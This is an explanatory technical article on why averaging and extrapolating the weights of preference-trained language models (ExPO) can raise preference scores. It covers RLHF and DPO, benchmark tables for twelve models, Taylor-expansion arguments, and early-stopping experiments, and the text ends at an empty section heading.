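# Why weight averaging and extrapolation improve aligned language models

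## What weight averaging and extrapolation do to an aligned model

Weight averaging and weight extrapolation make a new language model out of existing ones without further training. A language model is a function that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine that function, and training adjusts them gradually. Copies of a model saved at different points in training (checkpoints) share a layout, so each weight in one copy has a counterpart in the other. Averaging takes the mean of each pair of counterparts. Extrapolation takes the difference between an earlier and a later copy and adds some more of it to the later one.

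An averaged model sometimes outperforms every model that went into it, and an extrapolated chat model often scores higher on tests of human preference than the model it came from. It is not obvious that either operation should produce a working model, let alone a better one.

### From the starting model to the aligned model

Developers usually build a chat model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict very large amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on examples of good answers. The resulting checkpoint is the starting model, θ0, where θ stands for all the model's weights. Preference training starts from θ0 and uses judgements about which of two answers is better to produce the aligned model, θ1. "Aligned" here means only that the model's answers agree with those judgements more often than θ0's do.

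The older form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out step by step. The starting model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model r(x, y), a network that assigns one number to an answer y to a prompt x. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y1 to y2 is σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ is the logistic function; a lead of one unit of reward means a 73% chance of winning. In the last step the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, generates answers of its own, and reinforcement learning shifts its weights to maximize

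E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(πθ ‖ πref).

Here πθ is the policy's probability distribution over answers, πref is the starting model's distribution, which is held fixed, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(πθ / πref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when the policy favours answers that are improbable under the starting model. A larger β holds the policy closer to the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like the ones that people compared, and a policy without the penalty may collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The penalty limits how far the outputs move but does not directly limit how far the weights move.

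Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It assigns each answer an implicit reward, s(y) = β · log(πθ(y|x) / πref(y|x)), which measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. For every pair in the data, training then reduces the loss

−log σ(s(preferred answer) − s(rejected answer)).

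Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Plain offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. In iterative DPO, developers collect and label new answers from the current model between rounds, while online RLHF samples new answers throughout training.

### The line through two models

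The weight change is Δθ = θ1 − θ0. The models θ0 + γΔθ form a straight line in weight space, with the starting model at γ = 0 and the aligned model at γ = 1. For example, in a toy model with two weights, with θ0 = (1.00, −0.50) and θ1 = (1.04, −0.58), the weight change is Δθ = (0.04, −0.08).

Interpolation means choosing γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5 the result is (1.02, −0.54), halfway between the two models.

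Extrapolation means choosing γ above 1. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) named this procedure ExPO in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* and wrote it as θ1 + αΔθ, where α = γ − 1 is the extrapolation length. With α = 0.5, the toy model becomes (1.04 + 0.02, −0.58 − 0.04) = (1.06, −0.62). This point equals 1.5 · θ1 − 0.5 · θ0, a weighted average in which the starting model has a negative weight.

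Averaging several models requires at least one more checkpoint. Suppose a second preference-training run from the same θ0 ends at (0.98, −0.56). The equal average of the two aligned models is (1.01, −0.57). Measured from θ0, the first run changed the weights by (0.04, −0.08), the second by (−0.02, −0.06), and the average by (0.01, −0.07). Most of the change in the first weight cancels because the runs moved it in opposite directions, but the average keeps the decrease in the second weight because both runs lowered it.

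*ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained in several stages, gives one formula that covers all of these methods: θ0 + Σ λk(θk − θ0). Each specialized model θk contributes its weight change from θ0, multiplied by a coefficient λk of zero or more. If the coefficients sum to one, the result is an ordinary average of the specialized models. Without that constraint, the formula can also shrink or amplify individual changes. With a single model and λ = 1 + α, it reduces to ExPO.

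The usual name for such combinations is model merging. Unlike an ensemble, which runs several models and pools their predictions, a merged model needs no more resources to run than any one of the models combined in it, as the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

### Who averages weights, and for what

Several developers have described using weight averaging in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Cohere used it twice to build Command A. According to *Command A* (2025), separate teams fine-tuned experts in areas such as code and safety from one shared instruction-following checkpoint, and a linear average of these experts became the base for offline preference training. That training produced a second set of experts, which Cohere also averaged. The developers chose how much weight to give each expert by manual search. Giving an expert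 more weight usually helped in its own area, but the losses elsewhere were much harder to predict, and more complex merging rules brought no significant improvement. They also found that averaging an expert with the original base model could restore much of an ability that specialized training had damaged, particularly long-context work. After the final merge, they applied further fine-tuning, preference tuning and RLHF, partly to repair artifacts of the merging.

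Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists improved versions of two averaging methods, WARM for reward models and WARP for policies, among the foundations of its reinforcement learning stage. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI averaged one stage earlier, starting preference training of its reasoning model from a weighted average of two SFT checkpoints trained with different learning rates. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the base model that NVIDIA chose for alignment was already a merge of pretraining checkpoints, as was the base model released with the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

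Reports from September 2026 show the practice continuing in models that carry out long tasks with tools. In *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the Accio Team averaged two experts with equal weights, one trained for long tasks and the other for shorter ones. The average beat both parents on two benchmarks (AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench 2.1), fell between them on a third, and scored slightly below the stronger parent on a fourth. The team therefore treats merging as a way to balance abilities, and it trained the merged model further with reinforcement learning. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a self-hosted corporate model whose developers started three reinforcement learning runs from one SFT checkpoint, because long training in a single domain had damaged general performance. They merged the three experts by spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between models rather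 than the straight line of linear averaging, and then briefly fine-tuned the result.

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation is a serious alternative to averaging for combining specialists. A student model writes answers, and several specialist teachers supervise it token by token. NVIDIA adopted this method for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites a number of frontier reports that use it. *Branch and Consolidate* also proposes its own recipe, which uses merging only to initialize the student. Weight arithmetic is attractive because, unlike distillation, it needs no further training.

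### How a preference score comes about

Explanations of ExPO usually assume that preference training increases an alignment objective, ω, which maps a model's weights to its alignment quality. Nobody can measure ω directly, so researchers use preference scores instead. The results below depend on four of these scores.

The easiest measure to run is a reward-model score, which is the mean grade a reward model gives to the tested model's answers on a set of prompts. Its scale is arbitrary. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so comparing a mean of 6 from one reward model with a mean of 4 from another doesn't show which set of answers is better.

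AlpacaEval 2.0 uses pairwise comparisons instead of grades. The tested model answers 805 fixed instructions, and a judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a GPT-4 baseline. The raw win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Because such judges tend to favour longer answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the length-controlled win rate. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the identity of the model and the difference in length between the two answers. Removing the length term estimates how often the model would win at equal length. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on votes by human users, from 0.93 to 0.98. It is still incomplete. In *Following Length Constraints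 in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested in its instructions.

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's answers from 1 to 10 without comparing them to another model's. The questions are challenging, run over several turns, and cover subjects from role-play to mathematics.

### Twelve models, before and after

Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest test of extrapolation on finished models, using twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters whose starting and aligned checkpoints were both available. Five had been trained with offline DPO, two with iterative DPO and five with online RLHF. For each model they tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the highest mean reward on 1,000 development instructions from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They computed the reward with a separate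 model, RM-Mistral-7B, and did not use AlpacaEval or MT-Bench to choose α. The search needs only enough hardware to run the model, which for 7 billion parameters is one 24 GB graphics card.

The table gives each aligned model's score, with the gain from extrapolation in brackets. Gains in win rate are in percentage points.

| Model | Preference training | Chosen α | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
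|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | offline DPO | 0.3 | 6.7% (+3.8) | 10.0% (+3.6) | 6.85 (+0.02) |
| zephyr-7b-beta | offline DPO | 0.1 | 10.2% (+0.9) | 13.2% (+0.8) | 7.02 (+0.04) |
| tulu2-7b | offline DPO | 0.5 | 8.5% (+3.0) | 10.2% (+1.5) | 6.35 (+0.03) |
| tulu2-13b | offline DPO | 0.5 | 11.2% (+4.3) | 15.5% (+2.1) | 7.00 (+0.26) |
| tulu2-70b | offline DPO | 0.5 | 15.4% (+7.6) | 21.2% (+4.5) | 7.79 (+0.24) |
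| snorkel-7b-iter | iterative DPO | 0.3 | 24.7% (+4.1) | 24.0% (+2.4) | 7.63 (+0.07) |
| llama3-8b-iter | iterative DPO | 0.3 | 29.2% (+3.5) | 36.0% (+1.8) | 8.08 (+0.37) |
| starling-7b-alpha | online RLHF | 0.2 | 15.0% (+3.2) | 18.3% (+1.2) | 7.82 (+0.09) |
| starling-7b-beta | online RLHF | 0.5 | 26.6% (+3.0) | 25.8% (+0.7) | 8.10 (+0.08) |
| internlm2-1.8b | online RLHF | 0.5 | 3.8% (+1.5) | 4.0% (+0.3) | 5.17 (+0.08) |
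| internlm2-7b | online RLHF | 0.5 | 20.5% (+7.6) | 18.3% (+4.4) | 7.72 (+0.08) |
| internlm2-20b | online RLHF | 0.5 | 36.1% (+10.1) | 24.9% (+2.4) | 8.13 (+0.13) |

All twelve models improved on all three measures, but the size of the improvement depends a good deal on the measure. The mean gain in win rate is 4.4 points raw and 2.1 points after correcting for length. With the correction, the largest raw gain, 10.1 points for internlm2-20b, falls to 2.4, while tulu2-70b's gain falls from 7.6 to 4.5 and zephyr-7b-alpha's barely falls. On MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale, eight of the twelve gains are below 0.1 points.

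Some of the individual gains, such as the 0.7 points for starling-7b-beta, are too small to be convincing on their own. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 25% has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points, although comparing two models on the same instructions is more precise. The consistency of the gains across model sizes and training methods is better evidence. Seven of the twelve models did best at α = 0.5, the largest value in the search, so a longer step might have raised their scores further.

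These models are from 2023 and 2024, and later ones start with much higher win rates. In *Olmo 3*, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model has a length-controlled win rate of 43.9% after SFT and 50.6% after DPO. Both figures are higher than any in the table, even those with extrapolation, though the comparison is rough because the Olmo developers used their own evaluation setup. The twelve results don't show how much extrapolation would improve a model trained that heavily.

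### What needs explaining

Preference training changed each of tulu2-70b's 70 billion weights, and ExPO extended each change by half in the same direction. It did this without new answers, new human judgements, or a gradient to determine which weights to move further. ExPO used the reward model to choose α from five values, which added at most 2.3 bits of information. By comparison, the training split of UltraFeedback alone holds about 61,000 preference pairs.

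For all twelve models, stepping past θ1 along the line raised the preference score. Even without a theory of why this happens, we can conclude that training meant to raise human preference stopped, or was held back, at a point where a simple straight step could still improve the score.

When Cohere's developers average an expert with its base model, they move backward along the same kind of line that ExPO follows forward. If a score is smooth and still rising at θ1, a short step forward must raise it and a short step back must lower it. Both moves can be improvements only if they improve different things, and in these cases they do, since Cohere wanted to recover lost abilities and Zheng and colleagues wanted a higher preference score. An average of separately trained models is not on this line, and we need to explain how it can outscore every model in it, as the Occamy average did on two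 benchmarks.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that extrapolation works because the weight change is small enough for ω to be roughly linear along it, so moving further in a direction that has raised ω should keep raising it for a while.

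## The first-order argument for extrapolation

This suggestion rests on a few lines of calculus. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the first version in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. Zheng and colleagues published a second version in July 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, with a new title and a different derivation.

Both derivations concern the curve f(γ) = ω(θ0 + γΔθ), which gives the alignment quality at position γ on the line. Extrapolation works if f(1 + α) is greater than f(1), the quality of the aligned model.

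### Expanding at the aligned model

A Taylor expansion estimates a smooth function near a point from its value and derivatives at that point. Around γ = 1 it reads

f(1 + α) = f(1) + α · f′(1) + ½α² · f″(1) + …

A first-order approximation replaces the curve with its tangent, keeping the value and the slope term and dropping the rest. Halving the step halves the slope term but quarters the curvature term, so for a short enough step the slope determines whether the function goes up or down.

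In terms of the weights, the 2024 approximation is

ω(θ1 + αΔθ) ≈ ω(θ1) + α ∇ω(θ1) · Δθ.

The gradient ∇ω(θ1) has one entry per weight, the rate at which ω rises as that weight increases. The dot product multiplies each entry by the matching entry of Δθ and adds the products. In the toy model with two weights, Δθ was (0.04, −0.08). If the gradient at θ1 is (5, −10), the sum is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and a step of α = 0.5 should add 0.5 to ω. If the gradient is (5, 4), the sum is 0.2 − 0.32 = −0.12. Extending the weight change would then make the model worse, although many other moves would still improve it.

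The gradient therefore only has to point partly along Δθ. To support this condition, Zheng and colleagues assume that ω rises all the way from θ0 to θ1 and that θ1 is not already a local maximum. They describe ExPO as a "global gradient update". It reuses the sum of all the training steps so far, whereas an ordinary step uses the slope at the current weights. This sum is a reasonable guess at the uphill direction at θ1, but the derivation assumes that ω is still rising there, which is the most doubtful point in the argument.

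The 2024 paper also motivates ExPO by assuming that θ1 is an interpolation between θ0 and a better model θ2, a fraction m of the way from θ0 to θ2. Solving for θ2 gives the ExPO formula with α = 1/m − 1, so α is 0.5 if θ1 is two-thirds of the way there. But the algebra holds for every point beyond θ1 on that line, whether the model there is better or worse, so it gives no reason to expect that extrapolation will improve the model.

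### Expanding at the starting model

The 2025 derivation starts from θ0 instead. At γ = 1 the first-order expansion gives

ω(θ1) ≈ ω(θ0) + ∇ω(θ0) · Δθ.

Preference training raised ω, so ω(θ1) is greater than ω(θ0), and the slope term ∇ω(θ0) · Δθ must be positive. Setting γ = 1 + α in the same expansion and substituting the first line gives

ω(θ1 + αΔθ) ≈ ω(θ0) + (1 + α) ∇ω(θ0) · Δθ ≈ ω(θ1) + α ∇ω(θ0) · Δθ,

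which is greater than ω(θ1).

The change matters because researchers can check the new premise. They can score the starting and aligned models to see which is better, at least by a stand-in for ω, whereas the 2024 version needs the slope at θ1. But the 2025 approximation has to hold over a longer distance. For α = 0.5, the 2024 version follows a tangent for 0.5 times the length of Δθ, and the 2025 version follows one for 1.5 times the length of Δθ. If the curvature is constant, the neglected term is nine times as large in the 2025 version.

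The premise f(1) > f(0) also doesn't guarantee that extrapolation helps, because it implies only that the curve rises somewhere between the two models. Take f(γ) = 1.6γ − γ². Its slope at 0 is 1.6, and it rises from 0 at γ = 0 to 0.6 at γ = 1, so both the premise and the inferred positive slope are correct. Yet the curve peaks at γ = 0.8 and falls to 0.15 by γ = 1.5. Extending the tangent at θ0 to that point would give 2.4, and extending the straight line through the two endpoints would give 0.9. For any curve that bends downward at a constant rate, a better score at θ1 guarantees only that the peak lies past the midpoint between the models, but extrapolation improves on θ1 only if the peak lies past θ1.

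If the curve is close to straight, though, the 2025 version predicts that extrapolation should add α times the improvement from training. The results that Zheng and colleagues report for zephyr-7b-dpo, a standard research model, allow a rough test. DPO raised its raw AlpacaEval win rate from 4.7% to 14.7% and its length-controlled win rate from 8.7% to 17.3%. With α = 0.3, the predicted gains are 3.0 and 2.6 points, and the observed gains were 3.3 and 2.8. The agreement is good, but sampling error on a test of this size could hide moderate curvature.

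The forecast is less accurate over a longer step. For a model trained on 20% of the preference data, with α = 2.5, it predicts a raw gain of 9.8 points and a length-controlled gain of 10.5, while the observed gains were 14.2 and 8.4. The raw gain was larger than predicted and the length-controlled gain smaller, possibly because part of the extra step made the answers longer. The argument therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

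### What the argument assumes

Both versions depend on four conditions:

1. The weight change is small, in the sense that curvature along Δθ does not overwhelm the slope within the distance covered.
2. ω is still rising at θ1 in the direction of Δθ. The 2024 version assumes this outright. The 2025 version obtains it by assuming that the slope at θ0 persists.
3. Training led from θ0 to θ1. If the two models come from separate runs, ω may climb to a peak between them and then fall, even when θ1 is the better model. Zheng and colleagues offer this as the likely reason why extrapolation failed on the separately trained pairs they tried.
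4. Δθ tracks real preference quality. Extrapolation enlarges everything that training put into the weight change, including a habit of writing longer answers because longer answers tended to win.

Work outside language modeling provides evidence for the condition on training history. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) tunes two versions of a scenario generator, one for realistic scenarios and the other for adversarial ones. When the researchers moved along the line through these two models, preference rewards dropped sharply as soon as they left the segment between them. Adding multiples of the weight changes produced by preference training was much more stable. Both procedures extrapolate linearly, but the stable one used directions in which training had moved a model.

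### How small the weight change is

Zheng and colleagues begin their 2025 paper by observing that preference training typically changes the weights very little and adds no new knowledge. For zephyr-7b, they measured the Frobenius distance between checkpoints, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding weights. Supervised fine-tuning moved the model 0.9882 from its pretrained base, and DPO then moved it only 0.0357, about one twenty-eighth as far.

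That same small move tripled the model's raw win rate. A small change in weights can therefore greatly change behavior, and the argument works only if ω, which depends on behavior, is nearly linear. The Frobenius distance also depends on the units, so writing every weight in units a hundred times smaller would make it a hundred times larger without changing f(γ). The 2024 paper's criterion, that αΔθ be much smaller than θ1, doesn't guarantee near-linearity either, because a function can bend sharply within a tiny fraction of the length of θ1.

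A proof in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, shows what else one would have to know. A sufficiently small step improves an objective whenever its dot product with the gradient is positive. If the gradient also changes by at most L per unit of distance, there is an explicit limit on the step. Applied to ExPO, with s for the slope ∇ω(θ1) · Δθ, the same reasoning gives a gain of at least

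αs − ½Lα²‖Δθ‖²,

which is positive as long as α is below 2s / (L‖Δθ‖²). The Frobenius measurement supplies ‖Δθ‖ but neither s nor L. With s and L fixed, a shorter weight change would allow a longer extrapolation. But the slope s usually shrinks along with Δθ, so a small distance still can't settle how large α may be.

Extrapolation results show the curvature more directly. For five of the twelve open models in the ExPO test, the best α lay below the top of the search range, whereas a reward that rose in a straight line would have been highest at the top. The reward score for these five models had begun to fall by α = 0.5. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, extending the line through two checkpoints first raised the score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems,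 and then lowered it. With checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, the best result came at a predicted step of about 900, or γ = 3, so in some settings the straight-line forecast is useful even for steps that are far from small.

### What interpolation can test

Zheng and colleagues also scored models between the two endpoints. The reward score rises steadily as γ goes from 0 to 1 under two different reward models, so the pattern isn't specific to one of them. The steady rise rules out curves like the one above that peak at γ = 0.8. It also shows that the models between the endpoints work, which the arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee.

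The interpolation check shows that the curve rises between γ = 0 and γ = 1, but not that it is straight or continues upward beyond γ = 1. For example, f(γ) = 2γ − γ² would pass the check, but it is flat at γ = 1 and falls beyond that point, so every extrapolation would fail.

The spacing of the scores is more informative than the fact that they rise. If the scores rise linearly, each tenth of the segment contributes 10% of the total gain, whereas if they follow 2γ − γ², the first tenth contributes 19% and the last tenth 1%. A clear rise just before θ1 would therefore support the 2024 premise directly, because it estimates the slope where extrapolation begins. That estimate uses only models before θ1, so α still has to be small enough for the slope to stay similar beyond it.

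*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of models trained by reinforcement learning to write code, first checks whether checkpoints interpolated between the trained ones behave sensibly. Its main question is whether the arithmetic is still meaningful outside that interval, and answering it requires separate experiments.

### Why training would stop short

The curve 2γ − γ² is more than a convenient counterexample, because it is roughly what a fully converged training run should produce. *DisTaC* (2025), which prepares weight changes for merging, derives the relation for ordinary fine-tuning. At the minimum of a training loss the gradient is zero. Expanding the gradient around θ0 to first order gives

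g + HΔθ ≈ 0,

where g is the gradient at θ0 and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Over the length of Δθ, curvature uses up the whole of the initial slope. The loss has fallen, and its slope at θ0 did point downhill toward θ1, so everything the 2025 derivation asks for is in place. But there is nothing left to gain beyond θ1.

ExPO can then work only if training stopped before it converged, or if the objective it optimized differs from ω. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons to expect θ1 to fall short of maximizing ω. The first is regularization, such as the KL penalty in RLHF. A run that fully optimizes reward minus penalty ends where the slopes of the two terms are equal, so if the penalty is still growing along Δθ, the reward must be growing too. This explains why the slope at θ1 is positive and why the better model should lie further along Δθ.

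Their second reason is that the reward signal is sparse. People or reward models judge finished texts, and training uses those judgements to adjust billions of weights, so much of the information is lost or noisy. This is a good reason to think θ1 is not the best model available, but a weaker reason to extrapolate, because noise can change the direction of an update as easily as it can shorten it, and ExPO amplifies any noise in Δθ along with the rest.

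A training run may also end early. The 2025 paper emphasizes this case and applies ExPO to partially trained models. A positive slope at θ1 is most plausible for these models, and less plausible for a model whose developers trained it until the preference score stopped improving.

### Later derivations

In 2024 Zheng and colleagues called their explanation basic and left "more profound theoretical foundations" to future work. Several later papers use the same expansion.

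In *EpiCoDe*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply extrapolation to supervised fine-tuning on scarce data. Their earlier model is the checkpoint after one epoch (one pass through the data), and their later model is the checkpoint after two. Their derivation, like the 2024 one, expands at the later model. They require α to be much smaller than 1 and argue that the loss should still be falling along the weight change because the model has had too little training. (Their printed formula multiplies by the step length twice, which doesn't affect the sign.) For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, extrapolation raised accuracy by 0.64 points on legal questions and 1.67 on logical reasoning, and lowered it by 0.17 on mathematics, which is about one problem out of 659. For Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, it raised all three scores, by 0.60 to 1.32 points. These modest gains came without any preference data, so undertraining alone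 may be enough to make extrapolation useful. The choice of checkpoints also helps, because the change during the second epoch is more recent than the whole change from θ0, so the loss is more likely to still be falling along it.

Liu (2025), in *PEO*, makes the stronger claim that the weight change Δθ equals the learning rate times the gradient of the reward objective, apart from a second-order error. Extending Δθ is then the same as taking another gradient step. This would explain why Δθ points in a direction that increases the reward, since the dot product of a gradient with itself is always positive. However, the error is probably too large to ignore. Liu trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, averaged them, and extrapolated from the average. With Llama1-7B on one set of prompts, the helpfulness score was 1.51 after supervised fine-tuning, 5.24 after DPO for helpfulness,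 and 12.81 after the full procedure. The second increase is about twice the first. An approximation that holds only near the starting point is unlikely to apply to a step that changes behavior this much.

*Model Merging* (2026) shows that Liu's identity is exact after one epoch of gradient descent, when the weight change equals the negative gradient of the loss times a constant. After more epochs the identity is approximate, and the error grows with the square of the learning rate. In experiments on image tasks, the first epoch's gradient dominated the fine-tuning run in both size and direction, and merging models after one epoch worked as well as merging fully trained ones. These results are the best support for the 2025 version's slope at θ0, which no longer has to be inferred by comparing the endpoints. They don't establish the slope at θ1. The exact result also applies only loosely to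 language models, because their training updates the weights on small batches of data and rescales the gradient during training.

How far the initial direction stays valid has to be measured. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) fits a single direction to the first 75 steps of a reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and uses it to predict the weights at later steps. At later steps, the predicted change pointed less in the direction of the actual change and overshot its length by more. Training therefore bends away from its early direction, which counts against the idea that extrapolation reproduces further training. But ExPO only needs to reach weights where ω is higher than at θ1, even if further training would never have reached them.

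## How far to extrapolate, and where the argument fails

Under the first-order approximation, every unit of α adds the same amount to ω, so a step of 50 beats a step of 5 and there is no limit on how far to extrapolate. In practice, models stop working when α gets too large. Including the second-order term of the Taylor expansion makes the predicted ω a curve with a maximum at a finite α.

### Adding curvature

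Along the line, let

f(γ) = f(0) + aγ − ½bγ².

The number a is the slope at the starting model, ∇ω(θ0) · Δθ, and b is the rate at which that slope shrinks. At position γ the slope is a − bγ, so if b is positive, f rises until γ = a/b and falls after that.

The aligned model beats its starting model if f(1) − f(0) = a − ½b is positive, meaning a > ½b. A short step past the aligned model helps if the slope at γ = 1 is positive, meaning a > b. These two thresholds give three cases.

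| Slope at θ0 | Position of the peak | Aligned model against starting model | Best move from the aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a below ½b | before γ = 0.5 | worse | back more than halfway, or all the way |
| a between ½b and b | between γ = 0.5 and 1 | better | interpolate |
| a above b | past γ = 1 | better | extrapolate |

The earlier example 1.6γ − γ² has a = 1.6 and b = 2, so it falls in the middle row. A run that has fully converged on ω itself has a = b and is on the border between interpolation and extrapolation.

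When a exceeds b, the best extrapolation length is α = a/b − 1, which gives a gain of (a − b)²/2b over θ1. Because a parabola is symmetric about its peak, the model returns to the quality of θ1 at twice the best α and is worse beyond that. For example, if a = 3 and b = 2, training adds 2 to the score, and extrapolating to the best α of 0.5 adds another 0.25. At α = 1, that extra gain is gone. Extrapolating linearly from the two endpoints would give a predicted gain of 1 at α = 0.5, four times the actual gain.

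The same model shows how the best α should depend on the length of the training run. Let d be the length of Δθ, s the slope of ω per unit of distance in that direction, and k the curvature per unit of distance squared. Then a = sd and b = kd², so the peak is at γ = s/(kd), a distance of s/k from θ0. Neither this distance nor the peak's height above the starting model, s²/(2k), depends on d. So if longer training only moved the weights further in one fixed direction, longer runs would need a smaller α, and every run would lead to the same best model.

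Some evidence suggests that a parabola reasonably describes how scores vary with such coefficients. In *MAP*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) expanded a merged model's evaluation score to second order in the coefficients of its weight changes, assuming that the changes are small and the score smooth. They fitted this quadratic to the scores of a few dozen to a few hundred merged models, which avoided computing gradients or a Hessian. (For accuracy, which must lie between 0 and 1, they passed the quadratic through a logistic curve.) On image classifiers, the fit explained between 87% and 98% of the variance, with the lowest figure for merges of eight models. With a single weight change, their formula is the parabola above. But these results are for image classifiers rather than chat models, and in at least one variant of the method the coefficients started out between 0 and 1, so the fit is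 little evidence of what happens well past a trained model.

### Stopping preference training early

Zheng and colleagues varied the length of training. The full DPO run behind zephyr-7b-dpo takes 478 steps, one pass over the UltraFeedback training data. They repeated this run from the same starting model, stopping after 10%, 20% or 40% of the steps, and then searched for the best α for each checkpoint. In the table, each arrow goes from the trained model's score to the extrapolated model's score. The reward is the mean over AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The starting model scores 3.42 on reward, 4.7% on raw win rate and 8.7% on length-controlled win rate.

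| Share of the 478 steps | Best α | Reward | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 3.97 → 6.57 | 5.9% → 17.9% | 10.4% → 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.70 → 6.95 | 8.6% → 22.7% | 12.9% → 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 5.77 → 6.75 | 12.1% → 17.7% | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 6.16 → 6.52 | 14.7% → 18.0% | 17.3% → 20.2% |

Both predictions of the fixed-direction model are roughly right. The best α falls as training gets longer, and extrapolation shrinks the largest reward gap among the four trained models from 2.19 to 0.43. Most of the reward difference between a 48-step run and a 478-step run therefore comes from how far the weights have moved.

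The win rates are less consistent than the rewards. After extrapolation, the 10% and 40% models still have length-controlled win rates slightly below the 17.3% that full training reaches without extrapolation. Only the 20% model exceeds it, at 21.3%. That result comes from one training run, and each figure has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so the four-point lead is encouraging but not decisive. The reward column also somewhat overstates the benefit of extrapolation, because Zheng and colleagues used reward to choose α.

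Full training took about 12 hours of A100 time. Training for 20% of the steps took 2.5 hours and the search for α took another half hour, so together they took about a quarter as long as full training.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the falling α to the growing length of Δθ, since a longer weight change reaches the limit of the approximation at a smaller α. Length alone can't easily explain the fall. If the peak lay at a fixed distance from θ0, Δθ would have had to grow by a factor of 2.3 as the number of steps doubled from 20% to 40% of the run, but by only 15% over the remaining 60%. A warm-up phase with small early steps could produce some of that pattern. It seems more likely that the direction of Δθ also changed during training, and that the weights could be extrapolated less far in the later direction.

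### How far the straight line overshoots

The straight-line forecast, f(0) + (1 + α)(f(1) − f(0)), can be checked directly against the rewards in this experiment. Zheng and colleagues did not publish it, so the second column below is calculated from their figures.

| Share of the 478 steps | Straight-line forecast (own calculation) | Measured reward | Share of the forecast gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
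| 10% | 3.42 + 9 × 0.55 = 8.37 | 6.57 | 59% |
| 20% | 3.42 + 3.5 × 1.28 = 7.90 | 6.95 | 70% |
| 40% | 3.42 + 1.5 × 2.35 = 6.95 | 6.75 | 83% |
| 100% | 3.42 + 1.3 × 2.74 = 6.98 | 6.52 | 44% |

The forecast is too high every time, as expected for a curve that bends downward. Surprisingly, the shortest step, α = 0.3 on the fully trained model, achieved the smallest share of its forecast, though it had met its forecast on both win rates. How straight the line looks therefore depends on which score is used as well as on the length of the step.

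The parabola overestimates the best α in all four runs. Three scores determine its shape, those of the starting model, the aligned model and the extrapolated model. For the 20% run they give a = 1.39 and b = 0.22, which puts the peak at α = 5.4, whereas the search found the best α at 2.5. In the other three runs the fitted peak is at α = 10.5 instead of 8, 4.0 instead of 0.5, and 0.66 instead of 0.3. Part of the mismatch may come from the data, because Zheng and colleagues chose α on UltraFeedback's development set rather than on AlpacaEval's instructions.

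A further reason, suggested by their notes on the search, is that the curve is lopsided. In the 20% run, α = 3 scored higher than α = 1, so a symmetric curve would have to peak above 2. But α = 4 scored lower than the aligned model at α = 0, which would put the peak below 2, so no parabola fits. The 10% run has the same problem, with α = 8 scoring above α = 7 but α = 10 scoring below α = 5. In the 40% run, a step of 0.5 raised the development-set reward from 5.30 to 5.80, but a step of 0.6 left it below 5.30, so the last 0.1 lost more than the first 0.5 had gained.

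So the score rises along a gentle curve as α increases, then drops sharply. Past the best α, Zheng and colleagues saw abnormally long responses from models that wrote gibberish or failed to stop. A second-order expansion at θ0 cannot predict this breakdown, which depends on how the model behaves once its weights leave the region where it can write coherent text.

The quadratic model correctly predicts that performance peaks, and that the peak comes at a smaller α after longer training. But it predicts the peak's location poorly, and harm begins well below its predicted threshold of twice the best α. In practice, an α slightly too small loses little of the improvement, while one slightly too large can lose all of it, so it makes sense to search in small steps and choose a value on the low side.

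Zheng and colleagues capped α at 0.5 in the test on twelve open models, largely because 0.6 had failed in the one run at 40%. But the argument doesn't imply that performance would drop sharply at the same α in those twelve models.

### Longer training instead of a longer step

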